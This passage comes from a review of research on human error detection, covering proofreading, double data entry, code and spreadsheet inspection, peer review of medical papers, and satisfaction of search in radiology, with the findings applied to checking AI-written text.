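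False alarms were rare. On average, each student in the first group wrongly marked fewer than three correctly spelled words in the whole article. But how readily people mark text as wrong may depend on its appearance. *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces* (1993) reports no significant difference in accuracy between typewritten and typeset text, but readers raised more false alarms on the typewritten pages. Judges also rated the same text as needing more revision when it was typewritten. This may be because typewriting looks like a draft and people judge drafts more strictly. If so, they may be less likely to object to text that looks finished, as AI output usually does.

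All 40 of Harris and Perfetti's misspellings were non-words, such as "conferm", which a spelling checker would catch. A spelling checker may miss a real word in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from". Burgoyne compared the two kinds of error. He had students at Michigan State University write essays of about 500 words on college life, corrected their mistakes, and used a computer program to add 20 errors to each essay. Half were non-words ("nofes" for "notes") and half were real words that didn't fit ("like" for "life"). In the first session, 63 students proofread an essay and found 87 percent of the non-words and 85 percent of the wrong words, a difference that was not statistically significant. A week later, 48 of them proofread another essay and found 91 percent of the non-words and 81 percent of the wrong words. In a second experiment, 100 different students found 88 percent and 83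 percent. The differences in these last two results were statistically significant.

The study's design may explain why the gap is only 2 to 10 points. Whenever a wrong word made sense in its sentence, Burgoyne ran the program again to get a different set of errors. This was reasonable, since he needed every planted error to be clearly an error, but it removed the most dangerous wrong words. If a typist writes "the drug is now safe for children" instead of "not safe", only someone who checks the sentence against the facts will find the mistake. The rates of 81 to 85 percent apply to wrong words that turn a sentence into nonsense.

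Burgoyne's students also found 89 to 91 percent of errors in content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), compared with 82 to 84 percent in function words, which mainly serve grammar, like "or" and "are". Burgoyne points out that his function words were also shorter, and readers are more likely to skip short words. When Schmauder and colleagues matched the two kinds of word for length and frequency in a 2000 study, readers skipped about 17 percent of each. So the difference in detection may have more to do with length and familiarity than with grammar.

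### Do people find a larger share when there are more errors?

Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, gave 216 students at the University of New Mexico 15 pages from a book about Canada. He divided the students into six groups of 36 and gave each group a copy with a different number of errors. Every error was a missing letter, a wrong letter or two letters in the wrong order, and Ahr placed the errors using a table of random numbers. The students read the text once and could not go back over it.

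| Errors per five pages | Share found in the first ten pages |
|---|---|
| 6 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 120 | 79% |

The detection rate rose with error density up to about six errors per page, then fell somewhat at the highest density. False alarms ranged from three to six per reader over the ten pages and did not vary consistently with density, so the students with more errors to find don't seem to have done better just by marking more words. Ahr's explanation was that proofreaders who meet few errors come to expect few and become less ready to see one.

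The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The group with 15 errors per five pages found 87 percent in one five-page stretch and 70 percent in another, although the density was the same. For the last five pages, Ahr switched each reader to 6, 30 or 120 errors, and the detection rates averaged about 75, 74 and 80 percent, which weren't significantly different. The number of errors readers had met in the first ten pages also had no significant effect, though it should have if they had learned what to expect. The direction of the early results is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is.

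### Familiar text and one's own writing

Research by the psychologist Betty Ann Levy suggests that knowing a passage well makes it easier to proofread, though many people believe the opposite. Burgoyne describes her 1983 experiment, in which some people read clean versions of short passages several times before proofreading versions with errors such as "ahout" for "about". They found roughly 10 percent more of the errors than people who hadn't seen the passages, and worked faster. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the design and got the same result. They concluded that people who already understood a passage processed it more efficiently, which left more attention for the details, and that they weren't skimming. Levy and others later found the same advantage for wrong words, such as "sail" for "sale".

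The evidence for the popular belief comes from people reading their own work. In an experiment published in 1993 by Daneman and Stainton, students wrote an essay and then proofread either that essay, someone else's essay that they had read three times, or someone else's essay that they had never seen. Based on Burgoyne's comparisons with their results, students caught roughly 70 percent of the errors in their own essays, 90 percent in the familiar essays and 83 percent in the unfamiliar ones. In a second experiment, the students waited two weeks before proofreading, and those reading their own essays did as well as those reading a familiar essay by someone else.

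Daneman and Stainton reconciled the two findings by proposing that familiarity helps up to a point. Someone who has just written a text knows it so well that a few words call up the rest, so they read partly from memory. After two weeks that memory has faded, and the remaining familiarity helps them.

How people became familiar with the text may also matter. Harris and Perfetti describe a study by Pilotti and Chodorow in which familiarity made proofreading worse even though the text was someone else's. Pilotti and Chodorow suggested that this was because they tested people on separate sentences, whereas Levy used whole essays. In other work by Pilotti's group, people noticed more misspellings in a passage they had already typed out, but not in one they had used as a source for their own essay.

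This account assumes that people are worse at proofreading their own writing, which may not be true. Daneman and Stainton's first experiment had only 10 people in each group. When Burgoyne repeated it with about 30 in each, students who proofread their own essays found 89 percent of the errors and those who proofread someone else's found 83 percent. This reversed the earlier result, though the difference wasn't quite significant. He then had some students spend five minutes memorising an essay before proofreading it, to make them overly familiar with it. Those who memorised their own found 83 percent of the errors and those who memorised someone else's found 89 percent. This difference was in the predicted direction but again just short of significance.

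Burgoyne combined his four comparisons and found that people did 0.11 standard deviations worse on their own writing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. The results are about as consistent with no effect as with a modest one. He estimated that reliably detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would take 4,298 participants.

These experiments also don't test the best reason for having someone else check your work. A writer who believes that a wrong date is right won't notice the mistake, even after many readings or a long break. Burgoyne corrected the students' own mistakes and planted new ones, so he measured whether writers overlook slips that they didn't make.

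Whoever wrote the text, people who spent longer proofreading tended to find more errors in all of Burgoyne's tests (correlations of 0.19 to 0.35, the lowest not significant). But people speed up when they reread. In a 1990 study, readers going through an essay for the second time looked at fewer places in each sentence and spent less time on each.

### Copied data

Numbers are harder to proofread than prose because context is little help. A reader can see that "nofes" is wrong without looking anywhere else, but if someone copies 37 from a form as 73, the entry still looks plausible. Barchard and Pace (2011) note in *Preventing human error* that a single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero.

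People usually check copied data by looking back and forth between the original sheet and the screen, which researchers call visual checking. *Check it* (2011) describes double entry, in which someone types all the data a second time and the computer flags the places that need attention. Barchard and Pace randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets using double entry, visual checking or a single entry with no check. Double entry was more accurate than visual checking.

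*Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (Hensley, Grob and Barchard, 2011) compared visual checking, double entry and reading the data aloud. Double entry and reading aloud both removed significantly more errors than visual checking, which left 14 times as many errors in the data. This ratio gives only a minimum detection rate for the better method. If both groups started with the same number of errors, a method that left one-fourteenth as many as visual checking caught at least about 93 percent of them, since it would have caught that share even if visual checking had caught none.

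Double entry works better because a computer looks for the mismatches. Someone checking by eye can glance at a number, feel that it matches, and move on without reading it properly. Someone typing the number again has to read it from the sheet, and the computer then compares every pair of entries. A mistake gets through only if the typist makes it twice or resolves the mismatch wrongly.

Suppose a typist enters data twice, gets 1 entry in 100 wrong each time, and makes the same mistake in 10 percent of the cases where both entries are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, 1 entry in 100,000 will be wrong in the same way both times, so comparing the two versions won't reveal it. A visual checker who catches 85 percent of the mistakes would leave 150 wrong entries in 100,000. Pólya's estimate from two proofreaders also assumes independence, and that assumption fails here for similar reasons.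 If a handwritten 1 looks like a 7, the typist will probably read it as a 7 both times. Double entry also can't find a mistake on the original sheet.

The same principle can help with prose, even though a computer can't do the whole comparison. A person checking the figures in an AI-written summary could look up each one in the source and write down the source's figure before comparing the two. This is slower than rereading the summary, but rereading can't reveal a wrong number that fits its sentence.

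### Detection rates by type of error

| Error | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-word in a short essay | 87–91% | Burgoyne |
| One letter wrong | 88% | Ahr |
| Non-word that sounds like the right word | 83–84% (71% when reading for content) | Harris and Perfetti |
| Real word that doesn't fit | 81–85% | Burgoyne |
| Two letters swapped | 80% | Ahr |
| One letter missing | 74% | Ahr |
| Word missing | 52–57% (34% when reading for content) | Harris and Perfetti |
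| Word repeated | 48–54% (31% when reading for content) | Harris and Perfetti |

Differences of a few points between studies mean little, because the studies used different texts, readers and numbers of errors. The gap between misspellings and missing words is more reliable, because the same students looked for both in the same article. A careful reader can find any of the errors in the table from the page alone, but that often isn't true of errors of reasoning.

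All of these readers were students, and most took part for course credit. They had little at stake and usually read the text only once. Professional proofreaders might well find more errors, although qualified inspectors in the FAA's lighting experiment did only slightly better than other aircraft workers.

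## Checking reasoning in code, spreadsheets and manuscripts

Anyone who reads English can see that "nofes" is wrong, but to find an error in a spreadsheet formula, a program or the method of a medical trial, a reviewer has to work out what it does, decide what it should do, and compare the two. Checking an AI-written analysis takes the same steps, so experiments on code, spreadsheets and scientific papers are a closer guide to it than proofreading is. In these experiments, the share of errors that one person finds ranges from under 5 percent to about two-thirds, depending heavily on the kind of error and on whether the reviewer knew what to look for.

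### Software inspection

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal procedure for checking programs, which he called code inspection. The programmer first explains to a small team what the code is meant to do and how it is laid out. Each inspector studies the code alone and notes possible defects, and then the team meets to go through it together. One member, the reader, paraphrases each piece of code, the others raise defects, and a recorder logs them. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), an article on human error in spreadsheet work, recommends limiting an inspection to about two hours and 200 lines of code.

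Fagan also wanted teams to record and analyse their results, so there is a good deal of data. According to *Thinking is Bad*, research on software and spreadsheets has consistently found that individuals catch only 50 to 60 percent of errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that one round of team inspection catches 60 to 80 percent of the errors in software. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Powers Up Testing Strategies* reports at least 70 percent for inspections of a program's design and code combined. These figures summarise many results from different companies and laboratories. Companies usually estimate the total number of defects by adding those that inspectors found to those that turned up later. This total leaves out defects that nobody found, so, as with an expert audit, the true detection rates are probably somewhat lower.

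Reviewers catch far fewer errors when they work quickly. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), an article on a US law about company accounts and the spreadsheets used to prepare them, describes a 1991 study by Russell in which detection dropped sharply as inspectors went from 150 lines of code an hour to 750. It also describes Weller's 1993 analysis of more than 6,000 inspections, in which teams of four found between 29 and 108 percent more errors than teams of three, depending on how fast they worked. If both sizes of team were inspecting similar code, the higher figure implies that the teams of three caught less than half of the errors, because the teams of four found more than twice as many.

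The inspection meeting itself seems to contribute little. Votta examined 50 design inspections in industry and found that only about 5 percent of the defects were first found at the meeting, whereas Humphrey had estimated about 25 percent. Porter and colleagues got similar results in an experiment with graduate students. They also found that losses cancelled out the teams' gains, because inspectors never reported some of the defects they had noticed while preparing. Most of what a team adds therefore comes from several people reading separately.

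Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with running it in two kinds of tests. They had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs. Readers worked out what each small piece of code did and combined these into a description of the whole program, which they could compare with what the program was meant to do. Burke reports in *The best ways to find bugs in your code* that readers found 80 percent more faults per hour than testers, even though the code had no comments, and that this result went against the professionals' intuition.

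A method that finds more faults per hour can still miss many of them. The advantage may also depend on experience. In a later experiment, inexperienced people were as effective at reading code as at testing it, but they were most efficient when testing. In *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies and found the results often inconclusive. They recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. Testing requires work that a computer can run, which excludes most prose.

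### Reviewing code with and without a prompt

Most companies have since replaced formal inspection with a lighter process in which a colleague reads each proposed change on screen, at a time that suits them, and leaves comments. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how well reviewers working this way find security flaws. The 150 reviewers, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users.

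The researchers put two flaws in the code. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, where other people might read them. The program also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Some reviewers got no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of them also had to work through a checklist.

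| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions suited to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The last figure is 28 out of 41, which the paper misprints as 61 percent.)

One sentence of instruction therefore made a bigger difference than anything the FAA tried on its inspectors looking for cracks. Braz and colleagues write that it made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. If we pool both flaws and all three instructed groups, the detection rate rose from 12 to 54 percent, about four and a half times as high.

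The reviewers' own explanations fit the division of inspection into search and decision. Among those without instructions, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was that they had been focusing on something other than security. One wrote of "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture". The only person in that group who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. The most common reason for missing MD5 was lack of knowledge, even among reviewers who had been told to look for security problems.

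Reviewers who took longer were significantly more likely to find the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to object to MD5. This may be because extra time helps a reader trace where a password ends up but doesn't help one who believes MD5 is safe. However, the estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance.

Three of the reviewers who missed MD5 said finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment. People who sign off work may each be relying on a check that nobody does.

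The 46 to 68 percent may be higher than reviewers would usually achieve. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, and those who did may have been more diligent than most. The instruction also told reviewers what category of error to expect, which someone reading a chatbot's answer usually doesn't know. The figures count only the two planted flaws, so they don't show whether the instruction led people to raise more false alarms. Even with that instruction, and only 160 lines of code to review, about half of the reviewers missed code that wrote a password to a log.

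Neither checklist improved on the plain instruction, although both contained questions about the two flaws. Earlier experiments on inspection checklists had mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false positives. Three others found no significant difference in performance.

### Spreadsheets

People who don't consider themselves programmers write programs in the form of spreadsheets, and usually nobody inspects them. In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko used Fagan's procedure to test how well spreadsheet inspection would work. Participants inspected a spreadsheet alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent. Participants found a much smaller share of the errors in long formulas than in short ones.

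As with software, the groups gained only by pooling what their members had already found. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reported nearly the same figure for groups that never met. The researchers combined the results of students who had corrected a spreadsheet alone into every possible group of three, and counted an error as corrected if at least one member had corrected it. On average, these groups corrected 81 percent of the errors.

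Panko's groups of three missed 17 percent of the errors. If every error had the same 63 percent chance of being noticed by each reader, and the readers were independent, the groups would have missed only 0.37³, or 5 percent. One simple pattern that would produce both of his figures is that each person catches three-quarters of 84 percent of the errors, and nobody catches the other 16 percent. A fourth reader would then raise the detection rate only from 83 to 84 percent. The real errors surely don't divide into two groups this neatly, but, as with Tierney's misprints, some must be much harder to notice than others.

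Groups help most with the harder errors. *Thinking is Bad* reports that nearly all of the improvement in Panko's experiment came from the types of error that individuals had most trouble with. A single reader already catches most of the easy errors, so a second and third reader have few left to find.

Experience with spreadsheets seems to help people find errors less than one would hope. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* describes two studies from the 1990s in which Galletta and colleagues measured how well individuals found errors. Qualified accountants caught slightly more than business students, but people with a lot of spreadsheet experience caught no more than people with little.

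### Planted errors in scientific papers

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's peer reviewers, experts who assess manuscripts before publication. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or 25 percent.

Godlee mainly tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses in a paper when they have to sign their reports or don't know who wrote it. Neither made a significant difference. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know they were in an experiment. Their results did not differ significantly from the other groups', so there is no sign here that reviewers look harder when they know they are being studied.

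Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent.

Reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of scientific publishing, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same independent 29 percent chance of spotting each error, it would be about 1.4. So some reviewers were probably much better than others or put in much more effort.

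Training helped a little. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-study package, and describe the effects as small. Cochrane's review of research on training, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports one trial of error detection, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors (36 percent) and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30 percent). Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the benefit in the *BMJ* trial was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so training may have made them stricter as well as, or instead of, better at finding errors.

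Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found more errors than those who didn't. For example, over 60 percent of them noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40 percent of the others. This is partly to be expected, since a serious error is a good reason to reject a paper, but reviewers who already doubt a paper may also read it more critically.

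An experiment by Emerson and colleagues, described in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), supports this second explanation. 210 reviewers for two bone surgery journals each received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked or had made no difference. Reviewers found more errors when the treatment had made no difference, and rated the methods higher when it had worked.

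These detection rates of 25 to 33 percent are about half what Panko measured for individuals checking spreadsheets. Part of the gap may arise because peer reviewers are advising an editor, and a reviewer who has described two fatal flaws may not bother to list a third. The rates therefore measure the errors reviewers report, which may be fewer than the errors they notice.

### When readers are told to look for contradictions

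Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided that problem by asking people only to look for errors. They used a published report on a heart failure treatment that contained many discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true. The report gave 18.1 percent as a share of 200 patients, although each patient is half a percent, and gave the change from 1546 to 1539 as −29.3. It also recorded patients attending checks after they had died.

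The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average, readers found 4.7 percent of the 39 discrepancies, and 62 percent found none. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy was missed by 82 percent of readers.

Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes on the task. Many didn't do quite what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30 percent said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables, and many others said they had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions. But even readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time found only 11.5 percent of the discrepancies. One reader found 26 discrepancies, so the task wasn't impossible.

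Cole's team had analysed the report at length before the experiment and listed 37 discrepancies. Most of the readers found nothing, but others spotted two more in 20 minutes, so the list of 39 may also be incomplete.

### Errors that got past the experts

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built from the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at leading AI conferences and a journal. They then picked 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. It had flagged 316 mistakes of all kinds in these 60 papers. The researchers checked each one and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. One paper, for instance, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million.

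They judged that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect a paper's results or mislead a reader. The rest were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference. Because of how the researchers chose the 60 papers, the average of more than four confirmed mistakes per paper can't be generalized to all AI papers.

*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compares 50 retracted reports with 50 unretracted ones. There were 348 discrepancies in the retracted reports and 131 in the unretracted ones. At least half of the unretracted reports had none, so all 131 were in 25 reports at most.

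Mathematicians miss errors too, even when a problem has a single right answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted hundreds of very hard problems for FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI. In May 2026, a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected set came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems (147 of the original 350). Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12.

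The hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the others. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38 percent) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43 percent).

These figures count only the errors that escaped the experts. Nobody recorded how many the experts caught before publication, so the figures don't give a detection rate. The 147 faulty FrontierMath problems could be what remained after the vetters had caught 25 percent of the faulty ones, or 75 percent. The figures do show that expert vetting can leave errors in a large share of items, and that another round of checking by a different method can find them.

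### Slips, wrong logic, wrong assumptions and omissions

The detection rates in code and manuscripts vary so much partly because the errors differ in kind.

| Kind of error | Example | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and contradictions in figures | −29.3 where the change is −7 | 4.7% | Cole and colleagues |
| Wrong logic | Code that writes a password to a log | 3%; 46% with a prompt | Braz and colleagues |
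| Wrong assumption | Treating MD5 as safe | 21%; 57–68% with a prompt | Braz and colleagues |
| Weak method | Biased assignment of patients to treatments | 25–33% | Godlee; Schroter and colleagues |
| Omission | A trial report that doesn't describe its side effects properly | 20%; 86% with an item-by-item tool | Chauvin and colleagues |

Each row covers different reviewers and tasks, so the size of the gaps within rows is more informative than the order of the rows.

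Visible slips, such as misspellings, are the easiest errors to find. A slip in a number is as hard to spot as a subtle error, because it shows only if the reader does the subtraction, and few do. Wrong logic takes more effort to find because the reader has to follow the steps, but the extra effort helps, as it did for the reviewers who took longer over the password. A wrong assumption is harder to find because a reviewer who shares it will follow every step carefully and still agree. One of Braz's reviewers saw that the code used MD5 and passed it, expecting that someone could change the setting elsewhere in the software.

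Omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to look at. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) measured how often reviewers notice them. Pairs of experts checked 119 reports of medical trials, as first submitted to journals, for incomplete coverage of eight essential topics, such as how patients were assigned to treatments or what harm the treatment did. The journals' own reviewers had complained about only 20 percent of the incomplete topics, even counting complaints made by just one of a paper's reviewers.

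Those reviewers also objected to 23 percent of the topics that the experts considered complete, about the same rate as for incomplete topics, so their sensitivity (d′) was roughly zero. However, they were considering the whole paper and weren't trying to judge each topic.

Chauvin and colleagues then gave the same reports to 119 students and junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each took a short online course and used a tool that broke every topic into specific pieces of information to check for. They flagged 86 percent of the incomplete topics and wrongly flagged 39 percent of the complete ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, so the beginners were much better at telling complete topics from incomplete ones, and also more inclined to flag a topic as incomplete.

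The tool helped less with an error that reviewers can find only by opening another document. Researchers are supposed to register in advance what their trial will mainly measure, but some change it later. The journals' reviewers spotted 11 percent of these changes and the beginners spotted 61 percent, but the beginners also had a higher false alarm rate, 23 percent against 2 percent. Their sensitivity was only slightly higher, about 1.0 against about 0.8, so most of their extra detections came from being readier to call something a change.

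Chauvin's item-by-item tool and Braz's checklists were tested against different comparison groups, which may be why only the tool seemed to help. Chauvin compared beginners using the tool with reviewers whom nobody had asked to look for omissions. Braz's checklist users did no better than reviewers who already had a prompt, but they did far better than reviewers with no instructions. We can't tell from Chauvin's experiment how much of the benefit came from the tool and how much came from having a single clear task.

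Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check a list of what a report should contain. The emails probably made little or no difference to how complete the reports were. Chauvin's beginners, by contrast, had to answer yes or no for every item, so they couldn't skip any.

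## Why reviewers stop early or look without seeing

Unlike Chauvin's beginners, most reviewers decide for themselves what to look for and when to stop, and both decisions can lead to misses. Someone who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another, an effect called satisfaction of search. Someone concentrating on one task may also fail to notice something plainly visible but unrelated to it, which is called inattentional blindness.

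### The same X-ray with and without an added nodule

Radiologists described satisfaction of search in the 1960s. They thought that a radiologist who has found one abnormality feels satisfied that it accounts for the image and stops looking, which gave the effect its name. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, reports that nobody tested that explanation for about 30 years.

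A fair test is hard to design because an X-ray with two abnormalities usually differs in many other ways from an X-ray with one. In 1990, Berbaum and colleagues avoided this problem by taking chest X-rays that each showed a real abnormality and making copies with a simulated lung nodule, a small round growth, added. Radiologists said whether they saw an abnormality and how confident they were, and the researchers scored only how well they detected the original abnormality. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any difference in the scores had to come from the nodule.

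Radiologists were significantly worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was present. Researchers who later reanalysed the early experiments of this kind mostly found that hits had fallen while false alarms had stayed the same, so the radiologists had become less sensitive. In later experiments with digital X-rays, hits and false alarms both tended to fall. That looks more like a change of criterion, in which radiologists who have already reported one thing become reluctant to report anything else. Adamo and colleagues don't know why the pattern changed.

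A study of bone X-rays by Ashman and colleagues, published in 2000, appears to show a much larger effect. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) reports that radiologists in the study detected about 78 percent of first findings in cases that had several, but only about 40 percent of second and third findings. However, the study didn't compare identical images with and without the extra findings, and figures like these can arise without satisfaction of search. For example, if each X-ray has two fractures and a radiologist has an independent 53 percent chance of noticing each one, the radiologist will notice at least one fracture in 78 percent of cases, but will notice both in only 36 percent of those cases. If the "first" finding is whichever one the radiologist reported first, we should expect a large drop from chance alone.

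### How large and how reliable the effect is

Psychologists have reproduced the effect with people who have no medical training. In the usual experiment, students search a screen for Ts among shapes that look like Ls. Some Ts are dark and easy to see, and others are pale. Students find a smaller share of the pale Ts when the screen also contains a dark T.

The size of this effect depends on how researchers calculate it. Adamo and colleagues list four methods that researchers have applied to the same data, and they report the effect for each in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

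| How often students found the pale T after finding a dark one, compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Screens with only a pale T, counting both orders of finding | 0.93 |
| Screens with only a pale T, counting only cases where they found the dark T first | 1.63 |
| The same, but using screens that were identical apart from the dark T | 1.50 |
| The rate expected from the two-T screens if finding one had no effect on finding the other | 0.95 |

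The effect is statistically significant by every method, so it is reliable in this task, but the largest estimate is 1.75 times the smallest. The methods that give larger estimates are biased because they leave out cases in which a student found the pale T first. The pale T was often easy to find in those cases, so the pale Ts that remain are harder to find than average.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) allowed for this bias in an experiment closer to reading X-rays. They hid semi-transparent human faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each photograph had an easy-to-see face, a faint face, both or neither, and each participant saw only one version of a given photograph. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per photograph.

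The 60 members of the public found 58.3 percent of the faint faces when the photograph contained no other face and 48.1 percent of the same faces when it also contained an easy one. Eighteen radiologists tested at a conference found 68.5 percent and 50.0 percent. Both drops were statistically significant. The drop looks larger for the radiologists, but there were too few of them for a reliable comparison.

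Hollingworth and colleagues then looked only at the photographs where people had found the easy face first or had found nothing else. In those, the public found 46.2 percent of the faint faces. To work out what the rate would have been if finding the easy face had no effect, the researchers used a correction devised by Becker and colleagues:

expected rate = P × w / (P × w + 1 − P)

P is the chance of finding a faint face when it is alone, and w is the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. Multiplying by w removes the faint faces that people found first, which the observed rate also leaves out. With P at 0.583 and w at about 0.88, the expected rate is about 55 percent. The real drop is therefore about 9 percentage points, while a simple comparison with 58.3 percent gives 12.

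Adamo and colleagues cite an estimate that satisfaction of search accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of radiology error. It can seriously harm a patient even when the first find is a false alarm, because a radiologist who marks a harmless spot as suspicious may then miss a cancer elsewhere in the image.

### Do people stop too soon?

Several studies have found evidence against the explanation from the 1960s, which implies that people spend less time searching once they have found something. In 1991, Berbaum's team found that radiologists spent about as long on X-rays with an added nodule as on X-rays without one, although they missed more of the original abnormalities when the nodule was there. In 1998, the team tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the original abnormality for about as long in both versions. Psychologists found that students searching for letters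 rarely stopped straight after their first find. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes the idea that people end their search early as incorrect.

But total time is a poor measure because it includes the time the radiologist spends examining and reporting the nodule. Berbaum's team returned to the question in 2013 with CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. The readers, mostly trainees, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan. Their total time was about the same, but they searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly.

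Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the time that people spent reporting each face. People who missed a faint face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when it was the only face, and for 12.8 seconds when they had found an easy one. The radiologists also stopped sooner after finding an easy face, at 21.2 seconds compared with 31.9, even though the 21.2 seconds includes the time they took to report it. Among the public, those who kept searching longer after finding a face also missed fewer faint faces because of satisfaction of search. The correlation was −0.32, so differences in search time account for only about a tenth of the variation between people.

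These people may have had a good reason to stop. Each member of the public saw 60 photographs. A faint face appeared in 12 of the 36 photographs that had an easy face, and in 12 of the 24 that didn't. A person who had found an easy face had a one in three chance that there was another to find, compared with one in two for a person who had found nothing. The researchers didn't tell people these proportions, but people could have learned them as they went along. In an earlier experiment with letters, people who expected a second target searched for longer.

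In documents, by contrast, finding one error may make others more likely. If the 131 discrepancies in the unretracted trial reports described earlier had been scattered at random, only about four of the 50 reports would have been free of them, but at least half were. Errors seem to cluster, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to search the rest of the document more carefully.

Stopping early can't explain every miss. People searching for letters failed to look at about half of the second targets they missed, but in a 1995 study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. The radiologists had mostly looked in the right place but failed to recognise what they saw. Extra search time would help only if it gave them a better look at the same spot.

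### Looking for more of the same

Another explanation is that finding one thing primes people to look for similar things. A radiologist who has just found an obvious fracture may keep looking for obvious fractures and miss a subtle one. Berbaum's team found in 2001 that satisfaction of search was weaker when a patient had two minor fractures than when a patient had one major and one minor fracture. This gives the explanation some support, but a major fracture may take up more of a radiologist's attention, so similarity might not be the reason.

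Biggs and colleagues tested similarity more directly in 2015 with simulated X-rays of airport luggage and nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item. After finding one item, people were less likely to miss another if it was the same colour or in the same category (a gun and bullets, for example). They did best when the two items were identical, such as two pistols. Even then, they missed more than when there was only one item, so a bias towards similar things is only part of the cause.

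This matters for reviewers because documents contain many kinds of errors. If the same bias operates in reading, an editor who has just corrected three typos would be ready to spot a fourth but less ready to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow.

### Keeping the first find in mind

Having to remember an item already found may leave less attention for the rest of the search. In experiments by Cain and Mitroff, people missed fewer second letters if the first one disappeared from the screen once they had found it. In another experiment, the search ended as soon as people found one letter, and the same screen came back later without it. They then found the remaining letter as often as one that had been alone from the start. Memory may explain this result, but it also fits the theory that people stop too soon, because the returning screen gave them a fresh search.

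Some of the interference is very brief. People are more likely to miss a second letter if their eyes reach it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after they find the first. Distracting shapes close to the second letter also make it harder to find, but they have no effect when there is only one letter. Interference this brief could matter in a single image, but it is unlikely to explain why a reader who finds an error on page 2 of a report misses one on page 9.

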